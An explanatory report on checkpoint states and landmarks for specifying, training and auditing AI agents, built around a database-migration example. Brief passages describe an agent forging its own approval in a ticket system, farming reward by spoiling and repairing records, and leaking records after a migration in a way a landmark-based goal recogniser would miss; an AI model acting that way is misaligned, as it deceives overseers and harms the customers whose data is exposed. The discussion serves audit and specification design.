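# Checkpoint states as a unit for specifying and auditing agent behavior

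## What a checkpoint state is

A checkpoint state, or checkpoint, is a condition that must hold at some point while an agent works on a task. An agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as a language model that runs commands on a server or clicks through a website. For an agent that looks after a database, one checkpoint might be "a test restore of the backup has succeeded". Many researchers call a checkpoint a "milestone", and some call it a "subgoal".

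Checkpoints specify a few conditions an agent must meet along the way and leave the rest to the agent. People use them because testing only the end result doesn't check how the agent got there, and scripting every action rules out routes that would have worked just as well. The idea and most of its vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, and automated planning, the study of programs that work out a sequence of actions in advance.

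### Agents, states and trajectories

*Key Concepts in RL*, OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning, describes a loop between an agent and its environment, the world it acts on. At every step, the agent observes part of the environment and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of the action and sometimes on its own. For an agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database, the environment includes both databases, the backups, the access settings and the ticket system in which staff approve changes. An action is a single command or message.

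A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The agent usually sees only part of the state, called an observation in reinforcement learning. If a copy command reports success but drops ten thousand rows, the loss is part of the state whether or not the agent looks for it. The checker, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent has reached a checkpoint, also usually sees only part of the state.

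A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ). A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy of an agent built on a language model as the trained model itself, which chooses each action based on the whole history of the run so far. The choice usually involves some chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories from the same start.

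Reinforcement learning normally specifies a task through a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. The agent aims to maximize, on average, the sum of these rewards, which is called the return. A discount often makes later rewards count for less.

### The example: moving a customer database

The database agent will serve as the example throughout. Its task involves five conditions that must come true:

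- N: the new database is running.
- B: a test restore of the backup has succeeded.
- M: the copied records match the originals.
- A: a named person has approved the switch.
- S: live traffic goes to the new database.

B, M and A must come before S. Condition E, "people outside the company can read the records", must never hold.

Working with such conditions requires reducing a state, which may run to terabytes, to a few yes-or-no answers. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, do this with a labelling function, which takes a state and returns true or false for each condition. In the example, the function reduces every state to six answers.

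B and A refer to past events, so they are conditions on the present state only because the environment keeps records. The restore leaves a log entry and the approval leaves an entry in the ticket system. Without these records, a checker looking only at the current state could not tell a tested backup from an untested one.

N and A are on the list for different reasons. N is a landmark, a condition that becomes true in every possible solution, because no migration can succeed without starting the new database. A is a mandated checkpoint, listed because a company rule requires approval, even though an agent could technically switch traffic without it. Some researchers include only conditions like N. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test suite in which users change their minds while a web agent is working, defines a milestone as an "inevitable semantic stage" that any successful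 run reaches whatever route it takes. This definition lets the test suite introduce each change of mind at the same stage of progress for every agent. It would exclude sign-offs, though, which are a large part of why companies want checkpoints.

### The definition

A checkpoint is a function c that assigns 1 to each state where the checkpoint holds and 0 to each state where it does not. Equivalently, it is the set of states where the checkpoint holds. This set is often very large. For example, many different arrangements of files and tables count as "the new database is running".

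A checkpoint specification consists of a set of checkpoints, a partial order among them, and a final condition. A partial order says of some pairs which must come first and leaves other pairs free. In the example N, B, M, A and S are the checkpoints, the order puts B, M and A before S, and S is also the final condition, since traffic must still be going to the new database when the run ends. A trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when

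1. the final condition holds in the last state, sₙ;
2. every checkpoint holds in at least one state of the trajectory;
3. for every pair in which c must come before d, each state where d holds has an earlier state where c holds.

The second and third clauses are standard in automated planning. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the field's common language for describing problems so that users could constrain a plan's structure as well as its goal. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) gives exact definitions of these constraints. "Sometime" matches the second clause, and "SometimeBefore" matches the third. Another constraint, "Always", requires a condition to hold in every state. Such a condition is called an invariant, like "not E" in the example. These constraints form a small part of temporal logic, a formal language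 for statements about sequences.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test suite from Apple for assistants that operate software tools, uses a looser sense of "before". It arranges milestones in a graph with arrows from earlier to later, then searches for the best match between milestones and moments in the run that respects the arrows. Suppose the database agent switches traffic without approval, switches it back, obtains approval and switches again. The run passes on this reading because the approval and the second switch form a correct match. It fails the third clause above because the first switch had no approval before it. The strict reading is the right one for a safety rule, and "before" has that meaning from here on. ToolSandbox could catch the early switch with a separate device, the "minefield", which is an event that must not occur and that reduces the score of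 the whole run to zero if it does.

| Order in which the conditions come true | Result |
|---|---|
| B, N, M, A, S | Satisfies the specification |
| N, M, A, B, S | Satisfies the specification |
| N, B, M, S, A | Fails: the switch precedes the approval |
| N, M, A, S | Fails: B never holds |
| N, B, M, S, switch undone, A, S | Fails, though it passes on the looser reading |
| N, B, M, A, S, with E true during the copying | Satisfies the specification but breaks the invariant |

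If the conditions come true one at a time, the written order permits 30 sequences, because S comes after B, M and A in a quarter of the 120 orderings of five items. Only 12 of the 30 can happen, since records cannot match in a database that is not running. The specification need not mention this constraint because the environment enforces it.

A checkpoint state can also stop holding after it is reached. The definition requires only that M held at some moment before the switch, not that it still held at the switch. If customers keep editing their details in the old database after the comparison, the copy is out of date by the time traffic moves, but the run still satisfies the specification. A more careful author would replace M with "the old database accepts no more changes and the copied records match", which is much less likely to stop holding by accident.

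The definition covers only states, but in practice checkpoints often include conditions on actions too. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. Two of the four milestones are conditions on the state. The settings must show the service as on, and the message database must contain the right message. The other two require the assistant to call particular tools with the right arguments. These fit the definition if the log of calls counts as part of the state, but they restrict how the assistant can complete the task, so an assistant that found the phone number some other way would lose credit.

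### How many trajectories a specification admits

On a small grid, we can count the paths that each kind of specification allows. Suppose an agent travels across a ten-by-ten grid of cells, from (0,0) at the bottom left to (9,9) at the top right, moving one cell right or up at a time. Every path has 18 moves, nine of them to the right, so there are 48,620 possible paths, the number of ways to choose 9 moves out of 18.

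A final-state test accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has made the booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of how it got there.

Adding the checkpoint "the agent is in cell (4,4)" leaves 70 × 252 = 17,640 paths, because there are 70 ways to reach that cell and 252 ways to go on from it. Two checkpoints, at (3,3) and (6,6), split the path into three stretches with 20 possible routes each, which leaves 8,000 paths. If the agent must copy a full demonstration move for move, only one path remains.

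| Specification | Paths admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state test | 48,620 | 100% |
| Checkpoint at (4,4) | 17,640 | 36% |
| Checkpoints at (3,3) and (6,6) | 8,000 | 16% |
| Full demonstration | 1 | 0.002% |

Checkpoints generally constrain an agent more than a final-state test and less than a demonstration, but how much they constrain it depends far more on which checkpoints the author picks than on how many. The condition "column plus row equals nine" comes true once on every path, so requiring it excludes nothing. A single checkpoint in the top left corner, (0,9), leaves only the path that goes all the way up and then all the way right, so it is as restrictive as a demonstration. Checkpoints at (3,6) and (6,3) together exclude every path, since an agent that has visited either cell can no longer reach the other. The same three cases occur in real tasks, where nobody can count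 the paths to find out which one they have written.

A reward fits less neatly on this scale because it ranks trajectories, whereas a specification only accepts or rejects them. If the agent gets one point for visiting (3,3) and one for visiting (6,6), then 8,000 paths earn two points, 20,960 earn one and 19,660 earn none. An agent that maximizes the reward takes one of the same 8,000 paths, but the reward also ranks visiting one cell above visiting neither, and different point values could make one cell matter more than the other. A yes-or-no specification cannot express such a ranking. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when the policy and the environment are both deterministic, a temporal logic formula divides policies into two classes, so it cannot put three policies in strict order.

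Rewards also have limits in what they can specify. The reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that maximizing a sum of rewards captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this for the usual kind of reward, which depends on the current step and not on the history, and finds sets of acceptable policies that no such reward can pick out. One example has two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good must treat the two actions as equal in each state, which makes the forbidden policy just as good as the others. The paper also shows that a reward of this kind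 can work in this example if the acceptable policies may differ somewhat in value, as long as they all have a higher value than the forbidden one. A reward that may depend on the entire history avoids the problem more simply, by giving one point at the end of any run that satisfies the specification.

### Training target, score and audit evidence

Developers use checkpoints as training targets when a task is so long that agents reach the final reward too rarely to learn from it. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, study agents that earn a reward on arriving at certain intermediate states. They assume that an agent can pass through each of these states at most once per run. M in the database example violates this assumption, because an agent could repeatedly spoil and repair a record, earning a reward each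 time the records matched again. A designer would therefore have to reward M only once. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses K milestones to divide each training run into K + 1 segments. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats milestones as guidance toward the final goal for agents that navigate websites.

Scoring runs by checkpoints distinguishes a run that nearly succeeded from one that never got started. A database agent that stops after reaching N, B and M has passed three of five checkpoints, and a tester may give it partial credit. *AndroidLens* (2025), a test suite for agents that operate phone apps, measures progress this way. It uses a language model to check screenshots of the run, by default ten actions at a time, and determine which milestones the agent has reached.

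The third use is as evidence for someone deciding whether to rely on the work. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the running example, converting code from Oracle's database system to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Each piece of code has a status, and the paper lists the evidence that each status requires. "Generated" requires only that a converted script exists, "executable" requires that PostgreSQL has run it, and "accepted" requires that it has met every criterion for that piece. Out of 1,006 files, the system produced 623 converted scripts, and 380 of those ran. A manager who used "generated" as the checkpoint would have reported 62% of the files done, compared with 38% for "executable". Even a script that runs without an error may not do what the old code did.

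An auditor also needs a rule for checks that could not be completed. The migration system in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a lower level of verification when a test's dependency is missing, instead of counting the test as passed. For the database agent, if the record comparison crashed halfway, M would remain unestablished. Even if every check passes, the checks do not show what the agent did between them.

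### Other things called checkpoints

In this report, a checkpoint describes the environment, and two entirely different models can reach the same one. In machine learning, "checkpoint" more often means a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's policy. Developers save these copies during training so they can resume after a crash or compare earlier and later versions.

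"Checkpoint" can also mean a saved snapshot of a running system. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), which concerns moving an agent from one server or model to another, checkpointing an agent means capturing its memory, workflow state and pending work. A checkpoint state, by contrast, is a condition that a snapshot may or may not meet. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, states that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an external action the agent has already performed. For example, if the database agent has emailed every customer about the move, loading an earlier snapshot does not recall the emails. Snapshots are still useful for testing, because a tester can save an environment in which N, B and M already hold and start new runs from there, which is called a prepared start.

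## Finding the states a task requires

Writing a checkpoint specification requires deciding which conditions to include. Research on automated planning defines landmarks exactly, as the conditions that no solution can avoid, and has produced programs that find many of them from a formal description of the task. Nobody has such a description of everything an agent can do on a real server, so lists of conditions for language-model agents come from experts, other models or records of past work.

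### Landmarks and their orders

A planning task consists of the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions and two lists of effects, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that is true in at least one state along every plan. Facts that are true at the start and facts in the goal are trivially landmarks. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan in which it is never true.

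Their example comes from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and D sits on C. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. Two of the landmarks are "C is clear", meaning that nothing sits on C, and "the arm is holding C". Neither appears in the goal, but the arm has to lift C to move it, and it cannot do that while D is on top. The arm could pick up B and put it on D straight away, which would achieve half the goal, but D would still be on C, so the arm would have to take B off again.

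Planners also work out the order in which landmarks must come true. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe a program that won a 2008 planning competition. What they call a natural order between two landmarks is the strict "before" of a checkpoint specification. Three other orders say more about timing or about wasted effort:

- In a necessary order, the earlier landmark is true immediately before the later one becomes true, every time that happens. "C is clear" has this relation to "the arm is holding C".
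- In a greedy necessary order, this is only guaranteed the first time. C first becomes clear when the arm lifts D off it, so D must be clear just before. Later the arm could put A on C and remove it again, which would make C clear whether or not D was.
- In a reasonable order, reaching the later landmark first would force the agent to undo it and achieve it again. "C is clear" should come before "B is on D" for this reason.

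A reasonable order is a recommendation, and a successful run doesn't have to follow it. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, a planner forced to obey such orders would find no solution. Suppose the new database server needs an update that restarts it. Installing the update before starting the database is reasonable, since otherwise the agent has to start the database twice. But if the checkpoints required this order, a run that started the database first would fail even though it had only wasted a few minutes.

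Sometimes a task requires one of several conditions without requiring any particular one. In Richter and Westphal's example, a box must travel between two cities, and two planes are available. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, but "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a disjunctive landmark. In the database example, the agent might copy the records through an export file or through a live link between the two databases. "An export file exists or a live link is running" could then be a landmark if there is no other way to copy them.

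Actions on a real server can also fail or have unexpected results. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, extend the definition to such environments. A landmark must be true at some point in every history that reaches the goal, whatever policy produced it. To find landmarks, they replace each uncertain action with a certain one for each possible outcome, and prove that any landmark of the new task is also a landmark of the original. They also warn that pursuing landmarks one at a time can lead to a dead end. For example, the database agent could start the new database on the disk that held the only backup, overwriting it. N would hold, but no test restore could succeed.

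### Why planners find only some landmarks

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. No one knows a polynomial-time method for solving such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

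The proof uses the fact that deciding whether a planning task has a solution is itself PSPACE-complete. It adds a bypass to an arbitrary planning task. From a new starting point, the agent can either enter the original task or make a new fact L true, and from L it can jump directly to the goal. If the original task has a solution, the agent can reach the goal without L, so L is not a landmark. If the original task has no solution, every plan must use the bypass, so L is a landmark. Recognizing landmarks is therefore at least as hard as recognizing unsolvable tasks. It is also in PSPACE, because a fact outside the start and the goal is a landmark exactly when deleting every action that makes it true leaves the task unsolvable, and checking this needs only polynomial memory.

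Planners avoid the difficulty by finding only some of the landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues' method first works backwards from the goal. For example, to put C on A, the arm must be holding C, and to pick C up, C must be clear. At each stage, the method finds the earliest actions that could achieve a condition and adds the preconditions they all share as new candidate landmarks.

The program then tests each candidate by removing every action that achieves it and checking whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified task, where actions never make anything false. This check takes polynomial time. If the goal is unreachable even in the simplified task, the candidate is certainly a landmark. But the test misses some real landmarks, because the simplified task is easier than the real one.

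A small road map shows why the test is needed. A traveller can go from A to D through E or by a longer route through B and C. Working backwards from D, the program finds only the shorter route and proposes "the traveller is at E" as a required state. When it deletes all moves into E, D is still reachable by the longer route, so it drops the candidate.

*The More the Merrier?!* (Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) measured how much this method misses. The method found an average of 18.8 landmarks per problem, compared with 36.9 when a program tested every fact in turn. An incomplete list can still help a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a planner called FF on 20 large problems about a planetary rover collecting samples and images. An early version of FF solved one of them within the time limit, and all 20 when it worked from landmark to landmark.

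These problems had only one rover because with several rovers there were usually several ways to do each job, and hardly any landmarks remained. The same should hold for agents with many tools, because the more ways there are to do a task, the fewer conditions every solution shares.

### Landmarks, mandated checkpoints and usual steps

Besides landmarks, most specifications include mandated checkpoints, such as the approval, or usual steps, which most successful runs happen to include. The database example has no usual step, so the table adds an export file as one.

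| Condition | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| N: the new database is running | Landmark | Traffic cannot go to a database that is not running |
| B: a test restore has succeeded | Mandated | The migration can succeed with an untested backup |
| M: the copied records match | Landmark if the goal includes correct records, otherwise mandated | An agent can switch traffic to an incomplete copy |
| A: a named person has approved the switch | Mandated | The switch works without approval |
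| S: live traffic goes to the new database | Landmark | It is part of the goal |
| An export file exists | Usual step | A live link between the databases would also do |

M shows that whether a condition is a landmark depends on how the author states the goal and on which actions are available. If the traffic system cannot switch until the ticket system shows an approval, an approval entry becomes a landmark.

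A true landmark never causes a false fail, in which a valid run loses marks for taking a route the author did not foresee. The main danger is that passing it proves too little. For example, every migration passes N, including those that lose half the records. An author can also mistake a usual step for a landmark by overlooking a route that skips it.

If a check requires a step that is usual but not necessary, an agent that completes the task another way will wrongly fail. For example, an agent that copies the records over a live link would fail the export-file check despite doing the job at least as well. The author can remove the check or replace it with one that passes for any acceptable method.

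Authors are more likely to leave out mandated checkpoints. A program that studies the environment will not suggest one, because nothing breaks without it, so the list has to come from someone who knows the rules. Mandated checkpoints are also more exposed to false passes, where a checker counts a checkpoint as reached although nobody did the work. An agent cannot move traffic to a database that isn't running, but it may be able to enter an approval in the ticket system on its own.

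### Making lists for language-model agents

An expert can supply the company's rules as well as the technical requirements, but is also likely to write down the route they would take. One route can easily become part of a specification, as in ToolSandbox's text-message task, where two milestones require particular tool calls.

Language models can write such lists with far less human effort. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of agents on tasks such as writing research proposals, building structures in the game Minecraft and finding database faults. People or a language model outline the milestones for each task, and a language model monitors the run and records which ones the group has reached. The milestones are deliberately broad. In a research task, the agents can reach one by answering five key questions about their proposal or by improving an earlier set of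 answers. Broad wording rules out fewer ways of doing the task but leaves more to the monitoring model's judgment.

Zhu and colleagues compared their scores for communication and planning with human judgments. Agreement can show that a model grades roughly as people do, but not that every good run passes the listed milestones. A tester could check this with the planners' deletion test, forbidding the agent to reach a milestone and seeing whether it can still finish the task. One success proves that the milestone is not a landmark. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that it is one, since a better agent might succeed.

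Other methods start from recorded runs. MileGPO mines both successful and failed runs for milestones. Failed runs are useful because a condition that appears equally often in both groups does little to distinguish success from failure. But even a condition present in every successful run may only be a habit of the agent that produced them. If all 50 successful migrations created an export file, for example, the file may still have been unnecessary. OS-Themis instead selects the decisive steps of a run, about seven milestones per task, or 36% of the steps. A step can be decisive in one run and absent from another that works equally well, so the list needs testing on different routes before anyone uses it as a general specification.

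Software projects have a more detailed record, the history of commits, which are saved changes to the code. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, built a pipeline called DeepCommit that turns this history into a graph of milestones. Each milestone is a group of commits that together achieve one development goal, and the arrows show which milestones depend on which. The pipeline works as follows:

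1. It collects the commits between two releases and discards those that change only documentation, build settings and the like. It then records which commits edit lines written by earlier ones, which functions and classes each commit changes, and which files tend to change together.
2. A language-model agent picks "seed" commits, each of which starts a new line of development.
3. Further agents gather the commits that belong with each seed. A coordinating agent settles overlapping claims, so that every commit ends up in exactly one milestone, and checks that the dependencies contain no loops.
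4. Most arrows come from the record of edited lines. An agent adds less visible dependencies, such as a new function that calls an older one elsewhere in the code.
5. The pipeline splits very large milestones and merges very small ones with their neighbours.
6. It rebuilds the code for each milestone by applying the commits in the order the graph allows. When two changes conflict, an agent usually adds a missing arrow, and sometimes moves a commit to another milestone.
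7. It prepares an environment for each milestone in which the code compiles and the project's tests load, and removes tests that give inconsistent results.

The last two steps both build and test the graph, because a missing dependency often causes a conflict or a compile failure. The pipeline loaded 87.1% of the tests on average. Human experts guided it at key decisions, and the final set contains 98 human-verified milestones from seven open-source projects in five programming languages.

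This is much stronger validation than a plausible-looking list receives, but it shows only that the milestones can be built and tested in the given order. An arrow may just reflect how the original developers arranged their code. DeepCommit records a dependency when one feature edits lines that another introduced, even if a different team might have built the two features separately. Most of the arrows therefore describe one successful history, and only some are likely to hold for every way of writing the software.

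### Inferring a goal from the landmarks passed

Landmarks can also help an observer work out what an agent is trying to do, a task called goal recognition. The observer has a list of possible goals and sees some of the agent's actions. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, compute the landmarks of each possible goal and score the goal by how many of them the agent has passed. If a goal G consists of several subgoals g, the score is

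score(G) = (1 / number of subgoals) × Σ (landmarks of g reached / all landmarks of g),

where the sum runs over the subgoals. The program returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie. In the paper's example, a robot arm stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. After two observed moves, RED scores 0.66, SAD 0.58 and BED 0.54, and RED is correct.

The database agent is a simpler case. Suppose an observer wants to know whether it is moving the database or leaking the records, and treats each goal as a single subgoal. Moving the database has four landmarks: the state where the agent has opened the records, plus N, M and S. Leaking has three: the agent has opened the records, a connection to an outside machine is open, and outsiders can read the records (E).

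| Landmarks reached so far | Score for moving | Score for leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Records opened | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Records opened, N | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Records opened, N, M | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

In the first row, leaking scores higher only because its list of landmarks is shorter. Opening the records is necessary for both goals, so it should not favour either. Pereira and colleagues offer a second score that partly corrects for shared landmarks by weighting each landmark by one divided by the number of candidate goals that need it. Opening the records then has a weight of a half, and each of the other landmarks has a weight of one. The first row becomes 0.14 against 0.20, so leaking still wrongly scores higher. The second row becomes 0.43 against 0.20, a wider gap than before.

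The observer may have missed some actions, so when the program detects a landmark, it also counts every landmark that must come earlier. For example, traffic reaching the new database shows that the database was running. An auditor must not extend this inference to mandated checkpoints, because traffic can be moved without anyone's approval.

Gusmao and colleagues tested the method on problems from 14 planning domains, using Hoffmann and colleagues' method to find the landmarks. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the program returned.

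| Share of actions observed | Correct | Average number of goals returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.3% | 1.63 |
| 30% | 77.1% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 86.1% | 1.15 |
| 70% | 94.1% | 1.07 |
| 100% | 99.5% | 1.06 |

On a separate set of problems that included spurious actions, accuracy was 68.8% with half the actions observed and 91.3% with all of them. The longer lists had almost twice as many landmarks but raised accuracy in the table by at most seven percentage points, so many of the extra landmarks evidently did little to distinguish the candidate goals.

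These are good results for a method that only counts landmarks, but the test problems are easier than an audit. The true goal is always on the list of candidates, and the agent has only one goal. If the database agent finished the migration and then opened a connection to an outside machine, moving would score 1 and leaking 0.67, so the program would report an ordinary migration. Pereira (2020) adds in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* that most goal-recognition methods assume a complete and correct description of the environment. He develops methods that work when some preconditions and effects of actions are uncertain, which is closer to what an observer would know about an agent on a company's servers.

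## Training an agent to reach one state after another

An agent that works through a list of checkpoints needs a policy that can pursue whichever one comes next. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains such policies. Learning to reach a nearby goal is now fairly easy, and most of the difficulty is in connecting the path to one checkpoint with the path to the next.

### Policies and values that take a goal as input

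A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), chooses an action a based on the current state s and a goal g. The same trained network can direct the agent to (3,3) on the grid in one run and to (6,6) in the next. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats each goal as a yes-or-no function of the state, and a checkpoint works the same way.

A value function estimates how well placed the agent is to reach the goal. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give the agent a reward of 1 when it first reaches g, so the value is

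V(s, g) = E[γᵀ],

where E denotes the average over runs, T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.90, one 100 steps away has 0.37, and one 1,000 steps away has 0.00004.

If actions always have the same result, the best achievable value V* is a measure of distance. Passing through an intermediate state w can't be quicker than the shortest route, so

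V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) × V*(w, g),

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. Suppose the grid agent could move in all four directions. Going from (0,0) to (9,9) takes 18 moves, and still takes 18 by way of (4,4), but it takes 24 by way of (3,6) and then (6,3). A badly placed checkpoint therefore has a price in steps even when it leaves the task possible.

### Learning from runs that missed

An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues address this with hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the grid agent starts at (0,0) with the goal (3,3), moves right, right, up and right, and runs out of time at (3,1). Relabelling treats this as a successful attempt to reach (3,1).

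1. The program stores the run as four transitions. Each records the state before the move, the move, the state after it and the goal (3,3). All four rewards are 0.
2. It picks a goal that the run did reach, such as the last cell, (3,1).
3. It copies the transitions, writes (3,1) in place of (3,3), and recomputes the rewards. The last copy now has a reward of 1.
4. It trains the policy and value function on the originals and the copies together.

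The copies are valid data because the goal influenced which moves the agent chose but not where those moves led. The method requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose. In tests with a simulated robot arm, relabeling each transition with four or eight states from later in the same run worked best. With this relabeling, the first move above could also count as progress toward (2,1).

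In one test of relabelling, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

Relabelling also trains the policy to reach conditions nobody wanted. If a practice run of the database agent leaves the records open to outsiders, a relabelled copy of the run counts as a successful example of reaching E. A designer can exclude E from the replacement goals only if they have thought of it.

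*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents. After a failed run, its method, ECHO, prompts the model to name other goals it could have reached and write out a route to each, then keeps the shortest route in the agent's notes. The model's weights don't change. In one run in a text-based grid world, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star, so ECHO stored directions to the star.

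The agent, built on GPT-4o, earned 80% more reward in the grid world than a baseline that kept no such notes. ECHO writes routes that nobody has walked, so some could be wrong. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of them to follow, and it reached the goal in 34 cases. Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the route. Results were weaker in a simulated office where the agent had to question colleagues. There ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the baseline, but Reflexion, a method in which the model writes comments on its own performance, gave slightly more accurate answers.

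### Where the intermediate goals come from

Relabelling alone doesn't get an agent to very distant goals, even with more data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks. No method solved every task, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. They attribute the failures to the length of the tasks. Many methods train the value of each state on the estimated value of the next one, so errors build up along the route. Making the network up to 35 times larger did not fix this.

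SHARSA shortens the task horizon by having a higher-level policy propose an intermediate goal for a lower-level policy to pursue. The higher level can also be a planner that searches a map, or a language model. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Gemini-2.5-pro generates subgoals for a web agent from the task and the current web page.

Intermediate goals can also come from a demonstration. An agent that copies a demonstration action by action drifts away from it, because each small error puts it in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to err again. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaces the demonstration with a few waypoints, which are positions of the robot's joints or gripper. A program looks for the smallest set of waypoints whose connecting straight lines stay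 within a chosen distance of every point in the original movement. This made demonstrations seven to ten times shorter. For a simulated two-armed robot that learned from human demonstrations, using waypoints raised the success rate from 50% to 71% at passing a cube between its hands, and from 20% to 30% at inserting a peg.

These waypoints contain no information about the cube. They tend to fall at important moments because people stop moving in straight lines when they grasp or insert something. But the waypoints would be poor checkpoints for an audit, since an arm could pass through all of them with an empty gripper.

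Some methods keep part of the demonstration. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) describes HYDRA, which uses sparse waypoints while the arm moves through free space and dense actions once it touches something. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) reduces a single demonstration to one camera image, or keyframe, per subtask. The robot moves until its view lines up with the keyframe, then replays the recorded actions that followed. Both designs script the agent's actions only in the parts of a task where the route matters.

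A goal sequence can leave open how an agent reaches each goal. In *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022) reduced a demonstration by Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, to 19 pelvis positions. After about 707,000 training steps, the new policy reproduced the path of the pelvis, but its feet moved quite differently from the demonstrator's. Those positions would have been the wrong specification if the gait had mattered.

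### The chaining problem

The next checkpoint may be reachable from only some of the states that satisfy the current one. Chenu and colleagues call those states "valid" and the others "invalid". In their example, a car drives forward through a maze at constant speed and can only turn gradually. Each goal specifies the car's position but not its direction. If the car reaches the first goal facing a wall, it will crash before it can turn toward the second.

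Ordinary goal-conditioned training can favour the invalid arrival. Suppose the car can reach goal 1 in 10 steps facing the wall, or in 12 steps facing the opening that leads to goal 2. With the discount of 0.9 that Chenu and colleagues used for their car, the values at the start are as follows.

| Arrival at goal 1 | Goal 1 only | Both goals, goal 2 five steps later | Both goals, goal 2 twenty steps later |
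|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the wall, 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Facing the opening, 12 steps | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

An agent rewarded only for reaching goal 1 takes the faster route and crashes. If it is also rewarded for reaching goal 2, the slower route is better, provided goal 2 comes soon enough. When goal 2 is twenty steps further on, discounting shrinks its reward so much that the agent still takes the faster route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would take the slower route, which would be worth 1.61 compared with 0.90 for the faster one.

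Chenu and colleagues' algorithm, DCIL-II, works on this principle. It adds an index i to the state, giving the number of the goal the agent is pursuing. When the agent reaches goal i, it earns a reward of 1, the index goes up by one, and the run continues. The value of the step that reaches the goal is therefore 1 + γV(s′, i + 1), where s′ is the state the agent arrives in. If s′ is invalid, the second term is close to zero, so training steers the agent away from it. DCIL-II applies the same rule to relabelled transitions, so the agent also learns to prepare for the next goal on the way to a goal it reached by accident. In the car maze and in a task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf, DCIL-II learned faster than versions without the index or without relabelling.

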